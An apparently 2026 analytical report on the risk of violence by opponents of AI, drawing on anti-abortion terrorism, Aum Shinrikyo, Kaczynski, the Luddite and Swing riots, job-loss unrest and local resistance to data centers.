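Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Including earlier crimes, the group killed nearly 30 people. Japan executed 13 members for these crimes. Those 13 alone made up more than one in every 1,000 of the group's roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, a proportion that no other movement described here comes close to.

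Aum's violence began before its candidates failed to win seats in parliament. Members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, in November 1989, three months before the election. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, instead write that Aum turned to violence after the defeat, which would fit the idea that people become violent when lawful routes seem closed. Losing may still have made Asahara more ambitious.

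Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish passive apocalyptic groups, which prepare for the end and wait for it, from activist groups, which try to bring it about. Aum was an activist group. People who fear extinction from AI want to prevent a catastrophe, so they have no reason to copy Aum's aim. But they could still form a group with Aum's structure, in which followers cut themselves off from family and friends and are controlled by a leader nobody is allowed to question. In a group like that, one person's mistaken conclusion can become everyone's. An expert on Aum would worry much more about an isolated commune of people who feared AI than about a large public campaign with open meetings.

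### Ted Kaczynski, whose writings outlived his campaign

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor with no movement behind him, sent or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He objected to industrial technology mainly because he thought it destroyed human freedom, so fear of mass death doesn't describe his motive well. He is relevant here because his ideas spread after his campaign ended.

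Ted Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his manifesto. His violence won him an audience when the Washington Post printed it, but his brother recognized the ideas and phrases and contacted the FBI, which led to Kaczynski's imprisonment.

Kaczynski's audience took a long time to become active. HSToday quotes him as saying that only since 2011 had people been willing to spend much time doing research for him. That year the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people, copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. Luigi Mangione reportedly gave Kaczynski's manifesto four stars on a book-review site. The attackers of a San Diego mosque in 2026 also took inspiration from Kaczynski and, according to AlterNet, named "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material) among their motives. Italian police arrested an Instagram influencer over an alleged plot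 that Kaczynski had inspired.

Some of these people used Kaczynski's work for purposes he rejected. Before he died in 2023, he disowned both Individualists Tending to the Wild and the white supremacists who admired him. Police say they found a document on Daniel Moreno-Gama. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian report on McCabe's analysis, gives its title as *Your Last Warning*. Members of a future movement could likewise read it.

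People can agree with much of Kaczynski's diagnosis without adopting his methods. The Lowy Institute describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the whole technological system, but by legal and nonviolent means.

### A rough base rate

In ABC's poll, 33% of US adults, or about 90 million people, saw a high risk of extinction. The public record contains one alleged attacker motivated by this fear, Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty to both the federal and state charges. The simplest estimate is therefore one attacker per 90 million believers.

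Seven men appear to have committed the eleven anti-abortion murders, and a court found one of them unfit to stand trial. Gallup polls since the 1970s have found that 12 to 23% of adults want abortion to be illegal in all circumstances, with 17% in May 2026. The adult population averaged about 210 million over these decades, which gives roughly 35 million people with this view, or one killer for every five million.

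These two results are not comparable yet. Abortion opponents had 48 years in which to act, while widespread fear of extinction from AI dates from about May 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public warning. And Moreno-Gama allegedly tried to kill someone but did not succeed. A fairer measure counts murders and attempted murders together and divides by time as well:

rate = attacks ÷ (believers × years)

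For abortion, the rate is 37 ÷ (35 million × 48), or about 2.2 attacks a year per 100 million believers. For AI, it is 1 ÷ (90 million × 3.5), or about 0.3. By these figures, people who see a high extinction risk have been about one-seventh as likely to attack someone as strict opponents of abortion.

That answer depends heavily on who counts as a believer. PRRI's *New 50-State Survey Data* (2026), based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults, found that only 8% wanted abortion illegal in all cases. But a 2021 poll described in Mediaite's *STUNNING POLL* found that almost half of Americans agreed at least to some degree that abortion is the same as murdering a child. The share of people who fear AI varies similarly with the definition. The table repeats the calculation for several definitions.

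| Definition of a believer | Approximate number | Attacks on people per 100 million believers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases (lower estimate) | 17 million | 4.5 |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases (main estimate) | 35 million | 2.2 |
| Abortion is the same as murdering a child | 100 million | 0.8 |
| AI carries a high risk of extinction | 90 million | 0.3 |
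| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 46 million | 0.6 |
| Extinction from AI is likely, and AI is a top issue | 5 million | 6 |

Nobody has measured the two groups in the same way, and depending on the rows chosen, the rate for AI is anywhere from a fifteenth to about seven times the abortion rate. The highest AI figure, from the survey that Jain discusses, is somewhat unfair because it includes only people who care a great deal. If one in ten strict opponents of abortion cared that much, their rate would be about 22, well above the figure of 6 for AI.

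One attack is also very little to calculate from. If attacks occurred at random, observing one would be consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period. On that assumption, the true value for the main AI estimate of 0.3 could be as low as 0.01 or as high as 1.8. Excluding Moreno-Gama's case would reduce the count to zero.

The biggest problem with this calculation may be the short period it covers. In 1976, three years after *Roe*, the same calculation for abortion would have included one clinic arson and no murders, with nothing to suggest the violence of the 1990s. People who fear AI may also become more desperate as they think a deadline is approaching, whereas opponents of abortion had no such deadline.

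The comparison still helps in judging what a bad but familiar outcome would look like. If the 90 million people who see a high extinction risk became as violent as strict opponents of abortion have been, the United States could expect about two murders or attempted murders a year and a death roughly every 20 months. That would be a serious terrorist problem, especially for the people targeted, but far short of a civil war.

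### Whether violence helps a cause

Someone who expects extinction might accept those deaths if they stopped AI, so the results of earlier campaigns matter as much as their number. The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%.

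They think the main reason is size. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one, because parents, older people and cautious people can join a march or a strike. Large crowds are also more likely to include relatives of soldiers and police officers, who may then refuse to shoot.

Part of the gap could have other causes. Rebels may choose violence because they face a harsher government, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this. Peaceful campaigns that collapsed early may also be missing from the data. Success has become rarer for both kinds of campaign. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, against 8% of violent ones.

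A more basic objection is that these campaigns wanted to change who governs a country, while opponents of AI want to limit a technology. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and people who go to work, but an AI company can keep operating while a million people protest, as long as its own staff, suppliers and customers stay with it. We therefore can't use the 53% to estimate the chance that peaceful protest will restrain AI, or the 26% to estimate the chance that violence will. The finding about participation applies better to AI, because violence would frighten away many of the voters and workers that a campaign for new laws needs.

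Evidence from a democracy is more relevant. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests increased support in nearby areas for the Democrats, who were more favorable to civil rights. Violent protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election, possibly enough to decide the result.

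Extremists might still help moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 nonviolent campaigns in 2015 and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause gave no general advantage and tended to reduce participation. But in experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked 2,772 people about animal-rights and climate groups, and respondents supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction or violence.

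These results can both be true. People can easily tell the groups apart when they read a short description of each, but news coverage after a real attack may make them harder to distinguish, as when Garry Tan wrongly called Moreno-Gama a member of PauseAI. The experiments also measured immediate opinions, not whether people joined anything or whether a law passed.

Clinic attacks allow a more direct test, because they were meant to stop a particular activity. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Violent History of the Anti-Abortion Movement* calls terror one of the movement's most effective weapons, but does not measure its effect. *Aftershocks* (2011), by the economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer, does measure it, using more than 300 acts of extreme violence between 1973 and 2003. Abortion services fell in the areas attacked. The overall effect was much smaller because women traveled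 elsewhere, and AI work can move more easily than patients can.

The strongest counterexample is the Lemóniz nuclear power plant in Spain's Basque Country. Between 1978 and 1982 the separatist group ETA killed five people who worked on it, including two senior engineers, and the plant never opened. ETA's violence almost certainly contributed to that outcome. But a very large peaceful movement also opposed the plant, and when the Spanish government suspended its construction in 1984, it also suspended work on reactors in other regions that ETA had not attacked. ETA had weapons, money and considerable local support, and its target was one building that could not be moved. Opponents of Lemóniz could count stopping it as a victory even though reactors already operating in Spain kept running, whereas someone trying to prevent extinction would need AI companies everywhere to stop.

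## Job loss and mass unrest

Losing a job is a far smaller harm than extinction, but it could lead many more people to protest. Fear of extinction depends on an argument about the future, which people can doubt or forget. People who lose their jobs feel the loss immediately, often have neighbors in the same position, and can usually name the company responsible.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" in AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). She had a reason to stress the danger because she was launching RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI. No known attack was clearly motivated by job loss from AI, so the evidence has to come from the effects of earlier machines and recessions, and from how people vote when their work disappears.

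### What unemployment does to people

Social scientists disagree about whether losing work makes people more likely to fight.

The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that people rebel over relative deprivation, a gap between what they have and what they think they are owed. On this view, a slump that hurts everyone is less dangerous than a boom that leaves some people out. AI could produce such a boom. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, cites an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, an American labor research group, which found that employment in finance, insurance, information and professional services has fallen by about 2% since late 2022 while output has risen by about 16%. However, a 2012 review of 210 studies by Heather Smith, Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues found that relative deprivation had only a weak link with protest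 and other behavior. The link was stronger when people were angry about the gap as well as aware of it.

Loss of status is a related explanation. In 2017 the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall used surveys from 20 rich democracies in which people placed themselves on a ladder of social standing. Those who put themselves lower were more likely to support the populist right, and men without a degree had slipped down the ladder in many countries since the late 1980s. This is a correlation, and it concerns voting rather than violence. It is also unclear how it would apply to AI, which threatens the standing of lawyers, programmers and other graduates, who have so far been less drawn to the populist right than others.

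Economists often start from opportunity cost, the idea that a person with a good job gives up much more by joining a rebellion than a person with no job. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas tested this in Colombia's civil war. When coffee prices collapsed in the 1990s, violence rose most in the places that grew coffee, where wages had fallen. When oil prices rose, violence increased in oil regions, because there was more money to fight over. AI could in principle create both conditions by lowering wages and enriching a few companies. But Eli Berman and colleagues found in 2011 that in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, places with more unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks on government forces. And a supply of willing recruits matters only if somebody is recruiting. Colombia had guerrilla armies that fed and equipped their fighters and right-wing paramilitary groups that paid wages, while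 the United States has no comparable organizations.

Unemployment can also make people give up. The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, leaving most of its 478 families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel expected that hardship might make the villagers more political, but they classed about seven in ten families as resigned. People borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had more time and the library had stopped charging. But in Germany in the same years, the Communists gained votes where unemployment was high, and both they and the Nazis found street fighters among jobless men. Germany had organizations ready to use those men, which probably mattered more than any difference in how unemployment felt.

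### The Luddites

The best-known violence against machines began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire in 1811. They signed their threats as Ned Ludd, an invented leader, and broke roughly a thousand knitting frames in the first winter. The movement spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire, and its last large attack came in 1816.

The Luddites were mostly skilled workers. The knitters among them objected to employers who used knitting frames to make shoddy stockings with untrained labor, which lowered everyone's pay. They did not object to the frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old. The war with Napoleon had also hurt exports, and bread was expensive.

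Workers were losing lawful ways to protect their jobs. Unions were illegal. The Yorkshire wool finishers had paid lawyers to defend old laws that restricted machinery, and Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. The knitters asked for a new law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in 1812. That year Parliament also made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Violence also seemed to help, at least for a while. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their pay rates after the first attacks. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", since workers who couldn't legally strike could still threaten an employer's property. Such threats only work against somebody who can grant what the attackers want, as a local employer could.

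The violence was widespread but killed few people. In April 1812 Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner, while guards and soldiers killed several rioters at other mills. The government sent about 12,000 troops and almost certainly executed more people than the Luddites killed, including 17 men hanged at York in January 1813.

### The Swing riots

Workers sometimes attack machines, as the Luddites did, but it is unclear whether machines caused the Luddite unrest, because trade, food prices and politics were all bad at the same time. The Swing riots are a better test of whether machines cause unrest. Farm laborers began these riots in Kent in August 1830 and named them after another invented leader, "Captain Swing".

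In winter, when there was little other work, laborers earned up to half of their income by threshing grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks. A horse-drawn threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used farm surveys and 60 regional newspapers to map these machines across 9,674 parishes, then compared the map with a database of more than 3,000 riots, arsons and other incidents. The chance of unrest was 13.6% in parishes without a known machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

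That difference could mislead, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or places with machines might have had other problems. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where machines went but had no other reason to affect riots. Early threshing machines only paid for themselves on wheat, which English farmers were less likely to plant on heavy clay. As the share of clay in a parish's land rose from none to all, the number of machines fell by half and riots became much rarer. Before the machines spread, clay soil had made no difference to unrest.

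Using soil in this way, they estimate that each additional machine led to more than six additional riots. That figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had about 0.3 riots. Their list of machines is also very incomplete, since newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines. The study is strong evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, but much weaker evidence about how many riots each one caused.

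In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where laborers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had fenced off common land, so that laborers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep to get through the winter. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. They fit the idea that people riot when they can neither leave for other work nor live on something else.

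Caprettini and Voth describe Swing as the largest wave of unrest in English history, yet historians know of nobody the rioters killed. The courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out. Mass unrest over jobs can involve thousands of incidents, as Swing did, and still cause too few deaths to count as large-scale violence in the sense used here.

According to the 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, areas hit by the riots adopted new technology more slowly and took out fewer patents for decades. The riots may have contributed to this, but those areas may also have differed in other ways. Unrest might do less to slow AI, because a company that gives it up has to compete with others that keep it, while a farmer who gave up a threshing machine could still sell wheat in the next town.

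### Radical votes

In recent decades, people hurt by machines or imports have mostly reacted through voting. The closest American precedent is the surge in Chinese imports after 1999, which according to Daron Acemoglu and colleagues eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs by 2011. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) compared places whose industries competed directly with those imports to places where they didn't. They also looked at China's sales to other rich countries to rule out purely American causes. Exposed areas moved toward the Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, moderates lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and to liberal Democrats in areas where minorities were the majority.

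Robots seem to have had a similar effect in Europe. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used age, sex, education and region to estimate which job each person would have had before robots arrived, since people displaced by robots may already have changed jobs. The more exposed that job was to robots, the more likely the person was to support the radical right. In the United States, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if the use of robots had stopped growing a few years earlier. That estimate depends heavily on their model, since very small margins decided all three states.

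None of these studies measured violence. Radical voting might lead toward violence or substitute for it, and the Chinese import shock supports the second possibility. The shock destroyed more jobs than AI has so far, the losses were concentrated in particular towns, and most workers got little help, but no wave of riots followed. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that exposed counties had more deaths from drug overdoses, which suggests that many of the people harmed hurt themselves rather than the companies that moved their jobs.

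Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller found that right-wing extremist crime in German states was more common when and where unemployment was higher. Many such crimes are nonviolent propaganda offenses, such as displaying banned symbols. But the victims of the violent ones were often immigrants, who hadn't caused the unemployment. People angry about AI might likewise attack somebody who has nothing to do with AI, and nobody would record it as violence over technology.

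### Poverty and terrorism

Unemployment predicts even less well who becomes a terrorist. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action, mostly in the 1980s, with other Lebanese of similar age. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33% of the population, and 47% had at least a secondary education, compared with 38%. They also examined a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians and found that the unemployed were no more supportive of armed attacks on Israelis than people with jobs were.

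One objection is that terrorist groups choose among volunteers. If they prefer competent people, their members will be better educated than average even when poverty drives people to volunteer. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found some support for this among Palestinian suicide bombers. When unemployment was high, the groups recruited better-educated and more experienced attackers.

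That result is a little worrying because AI threatens educated workers first. It also fits Jasko and colleagues' finding that economic losses made violence more likely among people who were already political offenders. But in both cases a violent group or ideology came before the lost job. Job loss is much more likely to produce crowds than terrorists, and it could produce terrorists only if someone else had already built an organization for them to join.

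### The labor market in late 2026

So far there are few signs of layoffs that could set off mass protests. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. AI may be only part of the cause, since interest rates also rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

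US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). About 1.9 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Another 328,000 had stopped looking because they thought no jobs were available to them, a small-scale version of the resignation seen in Marienthal. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) also notes that the labor force had shrunk by about a million in a year, which holds the unemployment rate down. Economists suspect that retirement and tighter immigration caused the decline, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people gave up looking for work because of AI.

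Layoffs blamed on AI are rising from a low base. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same months, to 692,510, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). Companies may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales.

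Researchers disagree about whether AI is reducing hiring at all. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) cites a Stanford finding that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. But North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that a University of Maryland project analyzed 155 million job postings and found no sign that AI was reducing demand for workers, and some evidence that openings for new graduates had grown. The two results are partly compatible, because young programmers could be doing badly while graduates in general are not.

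What people believe about job loss may matter more than which researchers are right. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey by Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, who had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and about 9% said AI had helped them get promoted. Three percent of all American workers would be almost five million people, but employers have announced only about 214,000 cuts because of AI over the same period. The survey figure rests on fewer than 40 people, and many companies never announce their cuts, but the difference is so large that some workers probably blame AI for dismissals that their employers would explain differently.

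### Whether people who were never hired can organize

A dismissed worker has colleagues, perhaps a union, a dismissal date and a company to protest against, while someone who was never hired has none of these. The 1.5 million missing jobs are the difference between two lines on a chart, and no graduate can know whether one of those jobs would have been theirs. Even someone who has sent out 200 applications can't tell which rejections had anything to do with AI. This is an extreme form of the accountability gap, because no employer took anything away from a particular person.

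People who have never been hired may also have less financial support. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so they usually get nothing from it. Many live with their parents, which eases the hardship but also makes it less visible to neighbors. Others take worse jobs, as growth in the rest of the economy suggests, and are then too busy to protest.

Young people do have some advantages, such as time and phones, and those who finished college together know one another and often have similar debts. Young people are also the most pessimistic about work. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

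Unemployed graduates in Morocco founded a national association in 1991 and have demonstrated in front of parliament on and off ever since, mostly peacefully. They have usually demanded civil service jobs, because they had studied to work for the state and it was the employer that could still hire them. The Soufan Center lists high unemployment among the grievances behind recent youth protests in Kenya, Madagascar and Nepal. The protests in Nepal brought down the government within days.

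These crowds blamed politicians and corruption rather than a technology. If young Americans organized over missing jobs, they might do the same, and AI would be one complaint among several. That would make an attack on an AI company less likely to follow from this grievance. It wouldn't make unrest less likely, because a protest about rent, debt, corruption and jobs can attract far more people than one about software.

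### Five million jobs lost slowly or suddenly

If AI eliminated five million American jobs, the loss would equal about 3% of the labor force. The Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate, according to AP, is much higher, at 25 million jobs in five years.

In the slow case, the job losses are spread over ten years. Companies cut jobs mostly by not replacing people who leave, and the government pays long unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which partly makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. RAISE US and its partner states plan early tests of this, according to SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?* The economy loses about 42,000 jobs a month to AI. Even in the year before November 2026, which was weak, it gained an average of 67,000 a month, so total employment might never fall.

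In the sudden case, companies dismiss all five million people within six months and the government pays them nothing. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%.

| Condition | Slow, with income support | Sudden, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | A worse career, but the bills get paid | Lost homes and health insurance |
| A near deadline | None | The day the savings run out |
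| A reachable culprit | Vague, since few companies dismiss anyone | Employers that announced layoffs, and a government that refused to help |
| Lawful routes that seem closed | Several elections take place before the losses end | The next election may be more than a year away |
| An act that seems to help | There is no single decision to reverse | Unrest might force the government to pay |
| A group or moral code that permits it | Scattered people who don't know one another | Former colleagues and neighbors, most of whom would still reject killing |

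Slow job loss meets almost none of the conditions for mass unrest. It would probably lead to a long period of political discontent and more votes for radical parties, much as the surge in Chinese imports did. A few individuals might still become violent, but they would struggle to get many others to join them.

The sudden case meets the first three conditions strongly, and income support matters to most of the others as well. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008 and found that cuts in government spending tended to bring more demonstrations, riots and strikes, even after they accounted for the state of the economy. In India, Thiemo Fetzer found that bad monsoons used to lead to more insurgent violence, but that this link largely disappeared once the government guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year. In both studies, the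 government's response to lost income mattered as well as the loss itself.

Even so, unrest over sudden job losses would probably not cause many deaths in a rich democracy. The United States lost almost nine million jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, and unemployment reached 10%. The main protest movements that followed, the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, were largely peaceful. This is an imperfect test, because Congress extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states. In Greece, a harsher test, unemployment passed 27% in 2013 while the government was cutting spending, and most of the unemployed received no benefits. Greeks rioted repeatedly, and in 2010 a firebomb killed three bank employees in Athens, but the death toll never came close to that of a civil war.

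A government can also settle a protest about income by paying people, which Congress did within weeks during the pandemic in 2020. A protest about extinction would be harder to settle because AI would have to be stopped in every country. A sudden loss of jobs may therefore be safer than a slow one without support, which resembles the present situation of young graduates, because politicians could not ignore five million dismissals in six months but can spend years overlooking people who were never hired.

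Whether unrest over jobs becomes large-scale violence may depend more on the police and the army than on the unemployed. In Nepal, people were protesting against corruption and a lack of opportunities. Police gunfire killed 19 people on the first day, which gave protesters a much stronger reason to be angry, and crowds then burned the parliament.

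## Data centers and harm close to home

People who live beside a planned data center usually know who is responsible for it, unlike a graduate who was never hired. Mary Fakes lives about 300 yards from the site of a proposed $6 billion data center in the small town of Festus, Missouri. According to KBIA's *Data center opposition group sues Festus and proposed developer* (2026), she worries about the water it would use, and she no longer feels able to leave her house to her daughter because of possible health risks. She and other residents have sued the city and the developer.

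### Grievances that need no theory of superintelligence

Data centers can raise electricity bills in two ways. They compete with other customers for power, and utilities may build new lines and power plants for them and spread the cost over all customers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites a forecast that they will use roughly 20% of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6% today. It is harder to show that a data center raised a particular household's bill, because fuel prices and storm repairs also raise bills.

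Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, calls data centers' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive" in Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbors. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, or roughly what 200 American homes use.

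Other complaints concern noise, exhaust from gas turbines and the loss of open land. The Festus site covers 360 acres.

Secrecy adds insult to these harms. The Festus lawsuit alleges that officials met developers in groups of two or three to avoid the state's open-meetings law. In a text message the city later released, an official predicted that few people would take an interest in the plan because drivers passing at highway speed might mistake the public notice for a construction sign. Another official called the opponents "a sideshow of uneducated people," according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). Messages like these could make residents feel contempt for officials, and contempt is the emotion Tausch and colleagues linked most consistently to violent attitudes.

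A person can hold all these grievances and still think AI is overrated. The accountability gap is also much narrower than for most harms from AI, because people can point to a building, a developer and a recorded vote. Veilleux-Lepage expects some anger to shift to local officials as technology executives improve their security. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found signs of this online. Some of the most threatening language concerned local decisions about data centers, although most of the violent comments were about damaging buildings. The shots fired into Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis also fit the pattern of anger at local officials.

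But a few thousand voters can remove a council member they blame, whereas they have no vote on who runs OpenAI.

### Injuries blamed on a chatbot

Some families blame chatbots for a child's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, since suicides usually have several causes and teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

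These parents have a more serious grievance than almost anyone who lives near a data center, and they know which company they blame. They went to court and testified before the Senate. Garcia sued both Character.AI and Google, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. A lawsuit can establish what happened and force a company to change its product. Violence would do neither, so revenge is the only obvious motive for it.

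In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a Florida man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who came to believe that a conscious being lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. He wrote to the chatbot about taking revenge on the company's executives, but he never reached them. His father called the police during a crisis at home, and officers shot the man dead when he ran at them with a knife. As in the Altman case, his illness may explain the danger better than his grievance does.

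### How quickly opinion turned

Heatmap Pro, which sells data on local opposition to energy and technology projects, has commissioned four polls from Embold Research asking registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in favor and 42% were against. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and to 75% in August 2026, with 61% strongly opposed. The August 2026 poll surveyed 2,045 voters by text message and had a margin of error of 2.3 points. Common Dreams reports that even among Republicans, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points.

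In a September *New York Times*/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters, 61% opposed the construction of data centers and 34% supported it (Cawley, 2026, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*). The difference from Embold's 75% may come from how the questions were worded, since people often accept something in general that they would not want next door. Few of the voters considered the issue a top priority.

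A June poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, had a sharply different result. It found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, with more than a quarter taking neither side, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The firm's clients have an interest in such a result, but the poll's wording probably explains more of the difference, because people without a firm view often choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the same poll, 49% supported a temporary ban on construction and 16% opposed one.

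Most opponents are reacting to harms they expect but have not experienced. Fortune (2026) reports that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, but only 8% know for sure that they live near one. Many existing data centers are therefore probably fairly inoffensive. New ones are often much larger, though, so this offers limited reassurance to residents of Festus.

The rise in opposition doesn't seem to come from a growing fear of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points after March, to 61%, while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Embold's chief executive, Mike Greenfield, told Pluribus News that the growth was "mostly about energy costs." Dislike of AI still explains part of the opposition. In an August survey of 2,007 adults by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, most supported building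 data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support was lower for training AI.

### Why the anger has gone into politics

Opponents of data centers often win. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, and the council voted unanimously to remove data centers from its plan for a site. The project had been public for less than two weeks. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

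Estimates of halted investment for the third quarter vary. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion, while Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a Heatmap figure of about $130 billion. Companies don't always disclose a project's cost or the real reason for dropping it. Heatmap also found that developers had canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. If that is roughly right, attending meetings and signing petitions is far more likely to stop a data center than arson is.

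Festus is a harder case, because its residents won the election and still have not stopped the project. On March 30, 2026, hundreds of them packed a school gym to object, but the council approved the plan 6 to 2. About a week later, voters removed all four incumbents who were running (KCUR, *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member*, 2026). Opponents then gathered signatures to recall the mayor and three remaining council members. The officials' lawyer argued that disagreeing with a decision was not a valid reason for a recall (KCUR, *Data center opponents in a Missouri town file to recall mayor*, 2026), and in June the council refused, 4 to 3, to hold the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). The lawsuit remains, and on December 10 a judge will consider whether to decide it without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing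 set*).

People in Festus therefore have some reason to think that elections don't work, yet they have kept using lawful methods. After each defeat, they still had something else to try. A final loss in court, followed by construction, would be a harder test of whether they keep to lawful methods.

### Where the votes and moratoria stand

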